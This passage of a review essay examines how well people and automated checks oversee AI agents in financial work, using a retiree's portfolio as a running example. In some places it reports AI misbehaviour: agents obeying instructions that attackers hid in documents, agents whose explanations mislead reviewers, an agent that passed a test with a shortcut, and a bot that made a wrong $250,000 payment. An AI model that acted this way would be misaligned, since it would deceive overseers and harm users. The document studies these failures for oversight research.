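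No users tested OrchVis for the October 2025 paper, which lists user studies as future work. It is reasonable to hope that OrchVis helps users catch mismatches, but no detection rate supports this.

### Analysts' votes in a portfolio backtest

In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment*, Caner, Capponi and colleagues (2026) simulated portfolios on past market data. Adding human analysts to a pair of AI agents cut the best annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility, after trading costs) from 1.09 to 0.11. The best portfolio without the analysts returned 37.3% a year with a standard deviation of 34.1%.

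The simulation ran from October 2021 to April 2024 and covered the companies in the S&P 500. One agent, running on ChatGPT-3.5, wrote rules for choosing shares from a company's size, valuation and recent price performance. The other, a language model called FinBERT, scored financial news. The system kept the shares that both agents selected, or all their selections if they had none in common. Statistical methods then set the amount to invest in each share, in 18 ways.

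The analysts' "votes" came from a database of published recommendations, not from a review of the agents' choices. The researchers counted a large enough change in these recommendations from one month to the next as a vote to buy or sell. Adding these votes changed the rule so that a share needed support from any two of the three voters. It could therefore enter the portfolio if the analysts and only one agent backed it.

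The published comparison is between the best of 18 portfolios without analysts and the best of 18 with them, but these two portfolios used different methods. Adding analysts to the portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 1.09 lowered its ratio to −0.24. The ratio fell in 17 of the 18 cases, so the drop isn't specific to that portfolio. The size of the drop is less certain, because an annual Sharpe ratio near zero has a standard error of about 0.6 when estimated from 31 months of returns. The AI agents' advantage was small, since the best portfolio with no screening had a ratio of 1.01.

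Caner and colleagues attribute the drop to analysts' behavioural and emotional biases, though they also say more cautiously that it "may be related to overreaction" in volatile markets. The backtest cannot separate the effect of these biases from the effects of the changed voting rule or the way the researchers turned recommendations into votes. Replacing the analysts with random votes under the same two-out-of-three rule would show how much of the drop comes from the rule alone.

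In a shorter run, from November 2023 to April 2024, adding analysts to the pair of agents again cut the best ratio, from 8.16 to 1.42. But analysts alone reached 3.54, compared with 1.16 for the agent that wrote rules, and adding analysts to that agent raised its best result to 2.76. The analysts' recommendations evidently contained something useful, which also counts against a general claim that human judgement does harm, although six months of a rising market is very little data.

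The backtest measures skill at picking shares and does not account for any client's goals. The portfolio with the ratio of 1.09 would be a very poor choice for the retiree. In a year two standard deviations below its average, it would lose about 31%, or £62,000 of her £200,000, which is three times her limit. A reviewer would be right to reject it on her behalf, even though that might well lower her Sharpe ratio.

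## Tests of financial agents and of automated checks on them

A human reviewer has to catch the mistakes that agents make and software does not remove. Researchers do not need to recruit reviewers to measure which mistakes agents make and which ones software removes. Most have compared agents' work with company filings, a method that can reveal a false figure but not an unsuitable plan.

### Few false claims, many affected memos

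Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four agents each write a memo on each of 30 public companies for every quarter from 2023 to 2025, 1,440 memos in all. The agents worked in June and August 2026 and could use only the companies' official documents. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents. It counted a claim as false only if the documents directly contradicted it.

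| Agent's model | False claims | Claims per memo | Memos with a false claim | False claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.77% | 63 | 37% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28% | 50 | 41% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 48 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1.19% | 53 | 41% | 1.5 |

Small error rates add up over a long memo, as they do over a chain of handoffs. If false claims occurred independently, 43% of the DeepSeek agent's memos would contain at least one, close to the observed 40%. For the GPT-5.5 agent, 68% would, far above the observed 37%, because its false claims were concentrated in fewer memos. Of its 360 memos, 25 had six or more false claims. A reviewer who finds one false claim in a memo from this agent therefore has good reason to keep looking. The DeepSeek agent's errors were more scattered, and about one in every 85 of its claims was false. At a minute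 per claim, a reviewer would need almost an hour and a half, on average, to find each one.

People checked 200 of the claims the software had labelled false and agreed that 188 were false. The number of false claims the software missed is unknown. The paper describes an audit of 500 claims labelled as verified, but has placeholders instead of results. The 37% to 41% figure also includes memos whose only error is trivial.

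About a third of the GPT-5.5 agent's false claims were that a company hadn't disclosed something when it had. One memo described Home Depot's comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A reviewer who checked every figure in the memo against the filings would miss this error, because the memo gave no figure for comparable sales growth.

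### Why agents get answers wrong

In *FinVerify* (November 2026), Guan, Chen and colleagues classified 190 incorrect runs by financial agents according to the earliest cause of each wrong answer. The runs came from a dataset that Snorkel AI released in 2025.

| Cause | Runs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% | The agent used the wrong income table and reported an 8.9% fall in Walmart's foreign income, which had risen 65.6% |
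| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% | It called 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations the majority |
| Figures that don't belong together | 8 | 4.2% | It divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the wrong total |
| Wrong period | 3 | 1.6% | It compared Walmart's 2025 figure with Tesla's 2024 figure |
| Arithmetic or sign | 2 | 1.1% | It calculated a change of −6 in Citibank's pension expense and reported a $6 million increase |

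The shares are rough because a single call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, classified each run, and nobody checked the labels. But the pattern is clear enough to show that rechecking the agents' arithmetic would catch very few of these errors. A reviewer can check for most errors in the largest group if the screen shows the right source beside the figure. In the Walmart example, the reviewer would also have to know that the agent should have used income from continuing operations.

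An agent can also make an error in one run and not in another. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran one publicly available research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 requirements, although nothing about it had changed. It opened the filing for the wrong fiscal period in six of the seven runs for Amazon, and in only some runs for three other companies. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was no longer a leading model when the study appeared in November 2026, but one error-free test is weak evidence of reliability for any model whose results vary this much.

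Galeone and colleagues also had a language model diagnose 20 failed runs, and compared its diagnoses with those of four other models that hadn't seen its answers. The two diagnoses agreed on the fault in 75 of 80 comparisons, but placed it within five steps of each other in only 45. A reviewer given such a diagnosis would probably learn what had gone wrong but might still have to search for the step to correct.

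### What automated checks catch

FinVerify, another checking system, first has a language model list the numbers behind an answer, with a quotation from the evidence for each. Ordinary code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence, then applies fixed rules about sources, dates, units, calculations and definitions. The system accepts an answer only if it passes every rule that applies, rejects it if the code can prove a violation, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

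In one case, an agent gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, the correct sum of four items in the filing. But the company's own filed formula includes a fifth item, inventory, which brings the total to $13,750 million. FinVerify rejected the answer because it could read that formula.

Guan and colleagues compared the system with an LLM judge, a language model that just reads an answer and accepts or rejects it. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the results from November 2026 on three of their five test sets.

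| Test set | Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' multi-step analyses | FinVerify | 71% | 39% | 19% |
| | LLM judge | 36% | 7% | under 1% |
| Totals from company filings | FinVerify | 98% | 3% | under 1% |
| | LLM judge | 96% | 49% | under 1% |
| Questions about filings, some needing interpretation | FinVerify | 50% | 13% | 25% |
| | LLM judge | 55% | 49% | 0% |

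On the agents' analyses, 77% of the answers that FinVerify accepted were right, compared with 56% for the judge, mostly because FinVerify had a lower threshold for objecting. If undecided answers count as objections, the two were similarly good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 for FinVerify and 1.1 for the judge. On the totals from filings, FinVerify was better at this, with a d′ of 4.1 compared with 1.7. There it could recalculate the answer from data and formulas that companies file in machine-readable form. The judge didn't have those data, so the comparison can't separate the value of the rules from the value of the extra information.

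The system would save a reviewer less work than its accuracy suggests. It rejected or left undecided 267 of the 357 agent analyses, so a person would still have to look at three-quarters of them. Of the 90 it accepted, 21 were wrong. It might do worse on new cases, since Guan and colleagues derived their rules from the same 190 errors. No human reviewers took part. The retiree's memo could pass all these checks, because every figure in it is true.

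### Advice that follows one answer

Testing suitability requires facts about clients as well as companies. For *One Size Fits None*, published in April 2026, Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, time horizon, tolerance for risk and other circumstances varied almost independently. They asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then fitted statistical models that predicted the allocations from the client facts, and measured how much each fact contributed. If s is a fact's share of the total predictive weight, the concentration is

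C = Σs²

Five equally important facts would score 0.2, while one fact with 80% of the weight and four with 5% each would score 0.65. GPT-4o's allocation to shares scored 0.78.

In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight. Age and time horizon came next, with much less weight, and income had little. The full-sized GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo didn't test later models, but Bakshi and colleagues found that recommendations from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still changed greatly with the client's answer about risk.

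If the retiree and a 35-year-old saving for retirement both have a "moderate" risk level on file, a model that relies mainly on that label will put about half of each client's money into shares. Both memos can mention the client's age and time horizon, and both portfolios match the stated risk level. The plan may suit the younger client well because she has 30 years to recover from a bad year, while the retiree has only three. The retiree's reviewer sees only her memo and cannot know that someone in a very different position received the same plan.

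Better explanations can make this harder to notice. When GPT-5.4 had to search the web first, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Yet its explanations made the advice seem more personal, because they discussed individual clients' debts, taxes and need for ready cash more explicitly. Two other language models compared explanations for 100 clients. They judged those written with web search more relevant to the client 37% of the time and those written without it 3% of the time, with ties in the rest.

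A three-year horizon ought to change a plan substantially, and these results are a good reason for a reviewer to check whether it did. They don't prove that any particular portfolio was unsuitable, because risk tolerance should also matter a great deal and Ross and Lo didn't define a correct portfolio for each client. No clients or advisers took part.

*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) describes a similar problem in company research. A model could report a disclosure accurately when asked about it, but in a long context the same disclosure lost its influence on the model's investment judgement. The paper proposes giving the model the information again when it makes the decision. For the retiree, that would mean giving the portfolio agent her original 10% limit as well as the profile agent's summary.

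### Two designs that narrow the reviewer's task

Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, built a prototype that limits what agents can do and sorts the results for a credit reviewer. A routing component sends each question to one specialised tool. The database tool can read approved tables but can't change them, and a conventional statistical model, not a language model, estimates the risk of default. The reviewer then receives four kinds of information:

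- the estimated risk, with the facts that raised or lowered it;
- relevant passages from the lending policy;
- figures from the loan database;
- a summary that brings these together.

Keeping generated text separate from policy rules should stop a reviewer from mistaking a generated sentence for a rule. Tiwari tested the parts one by one and published the results in September 2026. The best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, the router chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases, and all six database queries worked. The test of the complete package covered one applicant and checked only that the expected parts were present. No credit reviewers used the package.

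On 56,311 loans from 2018, the risk model flagged 65% of the borrowers who defaulted and 34% of those who repaid. Only 26% of the flagged borrowers defaulted, so reviewers would have many flags to question. CredWise might help them decide which to overrule, but a list of the factors behind a score can hide the fact that the model ignored one, as it did in the FCA's credit experiment. Reviewers using CredWise should therefore see the full application too.

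*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes the second design, which drafts presentations for bankers. Before any writing starts, ordinary code builds a registry of figures, each with its value, unit, period and type of origin. The code then fills labelled slots in the text from the registry, and a further check rejects any number that didn't come from a slot. In the paper's invented example, the registry gives a debt ratio of 2.99, so a sentence with "about 3.0" fails. A title stating that the ratio fell also fails if the registered figures show a rise.

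A reviewer can then check a figure once in the registry instead of on every slide, but a wrong entry will appear everywhere the figure is used. The check would not cover "moderate risk", which contains no number. The system also records a named gap when information that the bank should hold is unavailable, which is more promising for the retiree. If a template required "client's maximum loss", its absence from her memo would be visible.

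The researchers tested the system on 17 presentations about real companies in September 2026. Seven LLM judges scored them 8.5 to 16.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than presentations the same model had written directly from a short prompt. The system also included templates, calculations and a better layout, so the test can't show how much the registry contributed. A practitioner gave written feedback during development, but no bankers rated the finished presentations.

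The judges' scores were erratic. Claude Sonnet gave one set of presentations an average of 86.8, then gave the same files 73.8 in a rerun five days later. Gibert and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The choice of judge also matters. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (April 2026), Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons between investment reports, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 31%. Newer models may do better, but a firm would have to test that with its own experts before letting a judge decide which memos a person never sees.

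### Can a model be the final judge of intent?

Checking a figure against a filing is easier than deciding what a client meant. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that language models can help users express their intent but can't be its final judge. They are mainly concerned with security, such as agents that delete the wrong files or obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. The underlying question is the same, because someone has to decide whether an action is what the user wanted. Their paper, from May 2026, gives five reasons for leaving that decision to people:

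1. A model judges actions against the user's request, and requests are often vague.
2. The deciding facts may not be in the request at all, and no model can recover information that it never received.
3. An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the judge in the same way.
4. When a user sets a rule directly, such as which folders an agent may read, code can enforce it exactly.
5. Of 21 agent products surveyed in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions and 16 let them set boundaries, but none relied on a model to check each action against the original request.

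The second reason is the most convincing, and the retiree's unstated view on withdrawals from her capital is an example of it. The fifth is much weaker, since companies may favour approval buttons because they are cheap to build or because they shift responsibility to the user. The survey also relied on public documentation.

The best argument for an automated judge starts with how poorly people do the job. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests and that users start clicking "OK" automatically. A model can read every line of a trace without tiring. They also cite two systems, AutoPermissions and RTBAS. AutoPermissions predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. RTBAS asked for confirmation only when an action seemed risky, and in controlled tests it stopped every targeted attack while reducing the agent's usefulness by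 only 2%. If a model can predict the user's answer and the user barely reads the question, asking adds delay but little protection. Investors' unstable answers about risk suggest that people can also be unreliable judges of their own intent.

This is a strong argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one for letting a model decide what they want. An accuracy of 85.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often users said yes. If they approved 85% of requests, a program that approved everything would score almost the same without catching any of the requests they rejected. Errors also accumulate, and at this accuracy the chance of getting ten independent predictions right is about 20%.

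A more basic problem is that users can approve outputs that don't match their intent. The retiree would probably have approved her memo, so a model that predicted her approvals perfectly would have passed it, leaving her with the wrong portfolio. A fair test would compare the model's output with what users want once they have seen the consequences, such as a possible loss of £35,000.

Wang and colleagues' proposals for using models as assistants fit her case better. A model could draft rules for her to edit, or look for ambiguities before the work begins. For example, it might flag that it is unclear whether withdrawals count towards her limit, and she would decide. Code could then enforce the limit without relying on a model to interpret what she meant.

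### When an agent explains itself

A reviewer who is unsure about a recommendation can ask the agent for its reasons, but those reasons may leave out something important. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide simulated portfolios among 51 American shares over 40 hourly decisions. The models gave reasons company by company for holding shares that tend to rise and fall together, and a separate risk check cut these positions back. A reviewer reading the reasons one at a time could agree with all of them and miss the combined risk.

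An agent's judgements about its own part in a decision can also be poor predictors of its behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game where bolder choices brought larger rewards and a greater risk of loss. Each pair's result depended on the midpoint of their two choices. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

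Among people who had played the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner when choosing were somewhat less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame (a correlation of −0.25). For the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight.

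That warning is sensible, but this experiment gives it limited support. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an old model by the time the study appeared in November 2026, and they were dividing responsibility rather than explaining their choices. Even among people, a correlation of −0.25 means one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Batra and colleagues provide more direct evidence that explanations can mislead. They found that agents had often settled on a new answer before writing their reasons.

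A reviewer can learn more by changing a fact and running the workflow again. For the retiree, the reviewer could run it five times with her real investment horizon of three years and five times with a horizon of thirty, since a single pair of runs might differ by chance. If the workflow puts about half her money into shares in both sets of runs, her horizon made little difference to the plan, even if the memo lists it as a reason.

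## Evidence from agents in daily use

In daily use, nobody knows in advance which outputs are faulty, so the share of faulty outputs that users catch is much harder to measure than in an experiment. Field studies can still record how often people check agents' work, when they step in and what they stop looking at as they gain experience.

### How common human checking is

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They received 306 valid survey responses and based their main results on 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 69 systems whose builders named a field, 44% were in finance and banking, though a system could count in more than one field.

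Human checking was the most common evaluation method (74%), followed by language models acting as judges (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Only 31 builders answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 systems. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through agent conferences, an online course and their own professional networks. They write that teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is only the share that used it at all.

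"Evaluation" covers expert testing during development and approval of outputs once the system is in use. A bank could have experts test a loan agent for three months, then let it run without human approval, and still be counted in the 74%.

The number of steps an agent takes before a person intervenes is more informative, because each additional step is another chance to depart from the client's intent. Agents took at most ten steps in 68% of the systems and fewer than five in 47%. TradingAgents would exceed ten if each model call counted as a step.

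These figures show that human review is common, but they don't show whether it works, because Pan and colleagues asked builders about their practices and did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. The builders' motives also give some reason to doubt that review is effective, since 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. A firm that buys an agent to save working hours will also be tempted to spend fewer hours on review.

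### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Some of the interviewed teams reduce reviewers' workload by having a language model score its confidence in each response. An expert then checks the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams automates insurance approvals for clinicians, and another assists cloud engineers. None of the 20 teams described a banking or investment product.

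Sorting by confidence would probably not help the retiree directly, because nothing in her memo would give a judge reason to doubt it. She would then depend on the random sample of high-confidence memos. If the expert reads 5% of those memos and catches 60% of the mismatches in the ones read, the chance of catching hers is 3%.

The sample is much better at exposing a fault that repeats. If the profile agent turns every precise loss limit into "moderate", and 100 clients state such a limit, the chance that the expert catches at least one is

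1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

By then, most of the hundred clients may already hold the wrong portfolio, so the firm would have to trace the fault to the profile stage and reopen the other cases. The 60% also holds only if the expert can see what each client originally said.

Slow feedback makes it hard for both the insurance team and lenders to tell whether the sorting works. The insurance team learned of some errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval.

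### When accountants step in

Bookkeeping provides the closest field evidence on how people correct generative AI in financial work. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The firms used software that classifies transactions and attaches a confidence score to its recommendations, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

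*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the study at length, reports that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who didn't. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 fewer hours in a 40-hour week. AI users finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and firms using AI divided their transactions among 12% more categories.

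Choi and Xie treat the faster closing of accounts and the finer categories as signs of better reporting, but neither measures accuracy. A firm that goes from 50 categories to 56 has a more detailed ledger even if it records a client dinner as staff training. Accounts may close sooner because the work went more smoothly or because people checked less of it. A pilot experiment gives better evidence of quality, in which Choi and Xie gave AI help to randomly chosen participants, who then categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others.

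The field results don't establish that AI caused the gains. Choi and Xie note in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), that the firms had chosen to use AI. Well-run firms may have adopted it earlier, and perhaps would have closed their accounts sooner than others even without it. Also, only about 10% of the accountants surveyed, some 28 people, used AI daily.

Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used the software 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which are income and costs recorded when they arise, whether or not money has changed hands. Accruals take more judgement, so the more experienced accountants were keeping more of the difficult work for themselves.

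They were also more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, write that accountants with less experience may follow the software's suggestions despite a low confidence score, or may make too little use of them. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, an article from Stanford's business school, says more firmly that junior staff are more likely to accept outputs even when the software has flagged them as uncertain. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' broader concern that accountants "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" when the AI suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

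Low scores therefore seem to help experienced people look in the right places, which is valuable when there are thousands of transactions. But people may step in more often without correcting more errors. Measuring correction would require an independent check of which of the software's categories were wrong.

Bookkeeping is also easier to check than investment advice. An accountant can often check a category against an invoice, but the retiree's reviewer needs a limit that the memo leaves out. A confidence score helps only if it is low when the output is wrong.

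### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Software developers have supervised agents for longer and in far greater numbers than finance staff have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it act without approval.

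People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet people also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Complacency would explain the first trend. After hundreds of sessions without a disaster, people would stop reading approval requests and then turn them off. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

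The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's interpretation, but less strongly than it first appears. The table shows the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude, in a sample of 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
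| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share is the same at every level of experience, such interruptions rose with experience from 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. Some may have replaced the corrections that new users make by refusing requests when they approve each step.

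The number of turns that needed an interruption is also unknown. An agent might go wrong in 10% of a new user's turns but 25% of an experienced user's, because the experienced user gives it harder work. Even if every interruption caught a real fault, the new user would then catch half of the faults and the experienced user 36%. The share of faults caught would have fallen even though interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. The figures are also averages over many people, so the users who interrupt most may not be the ones who have turned approvals off.

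Six months later, Anthropic published evidence that favours the complacency reading. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The post defends a feature in which software approves or blocks actions in place of the user, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do this badly. The 97% figure alone is also ambiguous, because perhaps only 3% of requests deserved refusal.

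Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data, so the gap may partly reflect who used each mode and for what. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, which doesn't include writing "moderate" in a client's profile.

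More encouragingly, the same post reports that users rejected the agent's plans 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they refused a single action. Users can compare a plan with what they want, which they can rarely do with a request to run one command. Some of those users were probably refining their ideas rather than catching a mistake, and in the experiments on everyday tasks people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones. Still, a financial workflow would do better to ask the retiree about one plan that states her possible loss in pounds than about thirty separate tool calls.

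Both readings are probably right, but about different faults. An attentive user can notice when an agent hangs or edits the wrong file, and experienced users may well react faster. The retiree's workflow would run smoothly, so she or her adviser could watch all of it without seeing a reason to interrupt.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to finance. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider data, while finance made up no more than a few percent. In one group of actions, agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether any real money moved.

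### What expertise adds when work goes wrong

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Under a similar division in an investment workflow, the client or adviser would set a loss limit and the agents would choose the funds. The line between planning and execution can be unclear, however. In the retiree's case, translating "10%" into a risk level changed the workflow's goal, even though it looks like a detail of execution.

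Claude also rated how well each person understood the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts ended with a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Subject knowledge mattered more than a programming background, and most of the benefit came from a working knowledge rather than mastery.

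These results are somewhat circular. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so users who handled a problem well were more likely to be rated as experts. The researchers also judged success from the transcript and could count a user's explicit confirmation as evidence. If the retiree had thanked the agents for her memo, the session might have counted as a verified success.

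### A right answer from the wrong method

Even an expert who knows the correct answer can miss a fault in how an agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent interprets a goal, turns it into a plan and carries out the plan. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap", and argue that each step creates its own opportunities for failure.

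One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

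An agent could easily do the same with funds. Suppose a portfolio divides its share holdings equally among five funds, which would lose 18%, 24%, 30%, 36% and 42% in a bad year. An agent that looks only at the middle fund will report a loss of 30%, which is also the correct average. A reviewer who compares the answer with an independent calculation will approve it. If the losses on the next client's funds are less evenly spread, the same shortcut could badly understate the overall loss. Checking a few final answers therefore isn't enough when a firm intends to reuse a workflow.

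In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher explained that such labels can be off by one video frame because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. The code runs without an error and the graph looks plausible, but every label is on the wrong frame. In finance, a shift of one row in a table of daily prices could let a simulated trading strategy use tomorrow's price to decide today's purchase, and that alone might make its returns look excellent.

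The researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs rather than following everything the agent did. These legs should move in opposite directions when a fly walks, so if they didn't, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. Accountants can similarly check that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity. These checks are quick because they rely on knowledge of the subject, but each one catches only certain errors. The one-frame shift would leave the legs moving in opposite directions, and a balance sheet can balance with an expense in the wrong category.

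Reading the whole record is rarely a practical alternative. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading for one line of output. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see its work and can control it. Builders, they say, tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect users' knowledge of the agent and their view of its work. An adviser who has to sign the retiree's memo without seeing her original instruction is in this position. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people like this adviser, who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

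The laboratory team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose its own method, while a detailed one could give away the solution. Scientists testing an agent have good reason to hold back instructions, but a financial client doesn't, so she should state every limit she knows of.

This evidence consists of a few detailed cases and includes no error rates. The scientists were testing agents rather than relying on them, so they had more time and more reason to examine the methods than a credit officer with a queue of applications. The same kinds of failure should occur in finance too, because they arise from translating a goal into steps and moving data between tools, but their frequency may be quite different.

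### Reported incidents

Reliable accounts of how financial agents acted against their users' wishes are hard to find. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such mistakes. Anyone who saw the amount before the payment went out would have recognised the error, and a fixed cap on payments could have blocked it without anyone having to judge intent.

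The size of the payment doesn't show whether the owner had to approve it, what an approval screen would have shown, or how soon the owner noticed. Without those details, the incident can't be used to judge human oversight, because there may not have been any. The SEC's order on Knight Capital gave this kind of detail about the firm's 2012 losses, including the time of the first warning email. A similar investigation of this payment would be far more useful than the amount alone.

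Public incidents will also tend to overrepresent errors that people notice. People usually notice within hours or days when a quarter of a million dollars leaves an account, but they may never notice that a portfolio is unsuitable.
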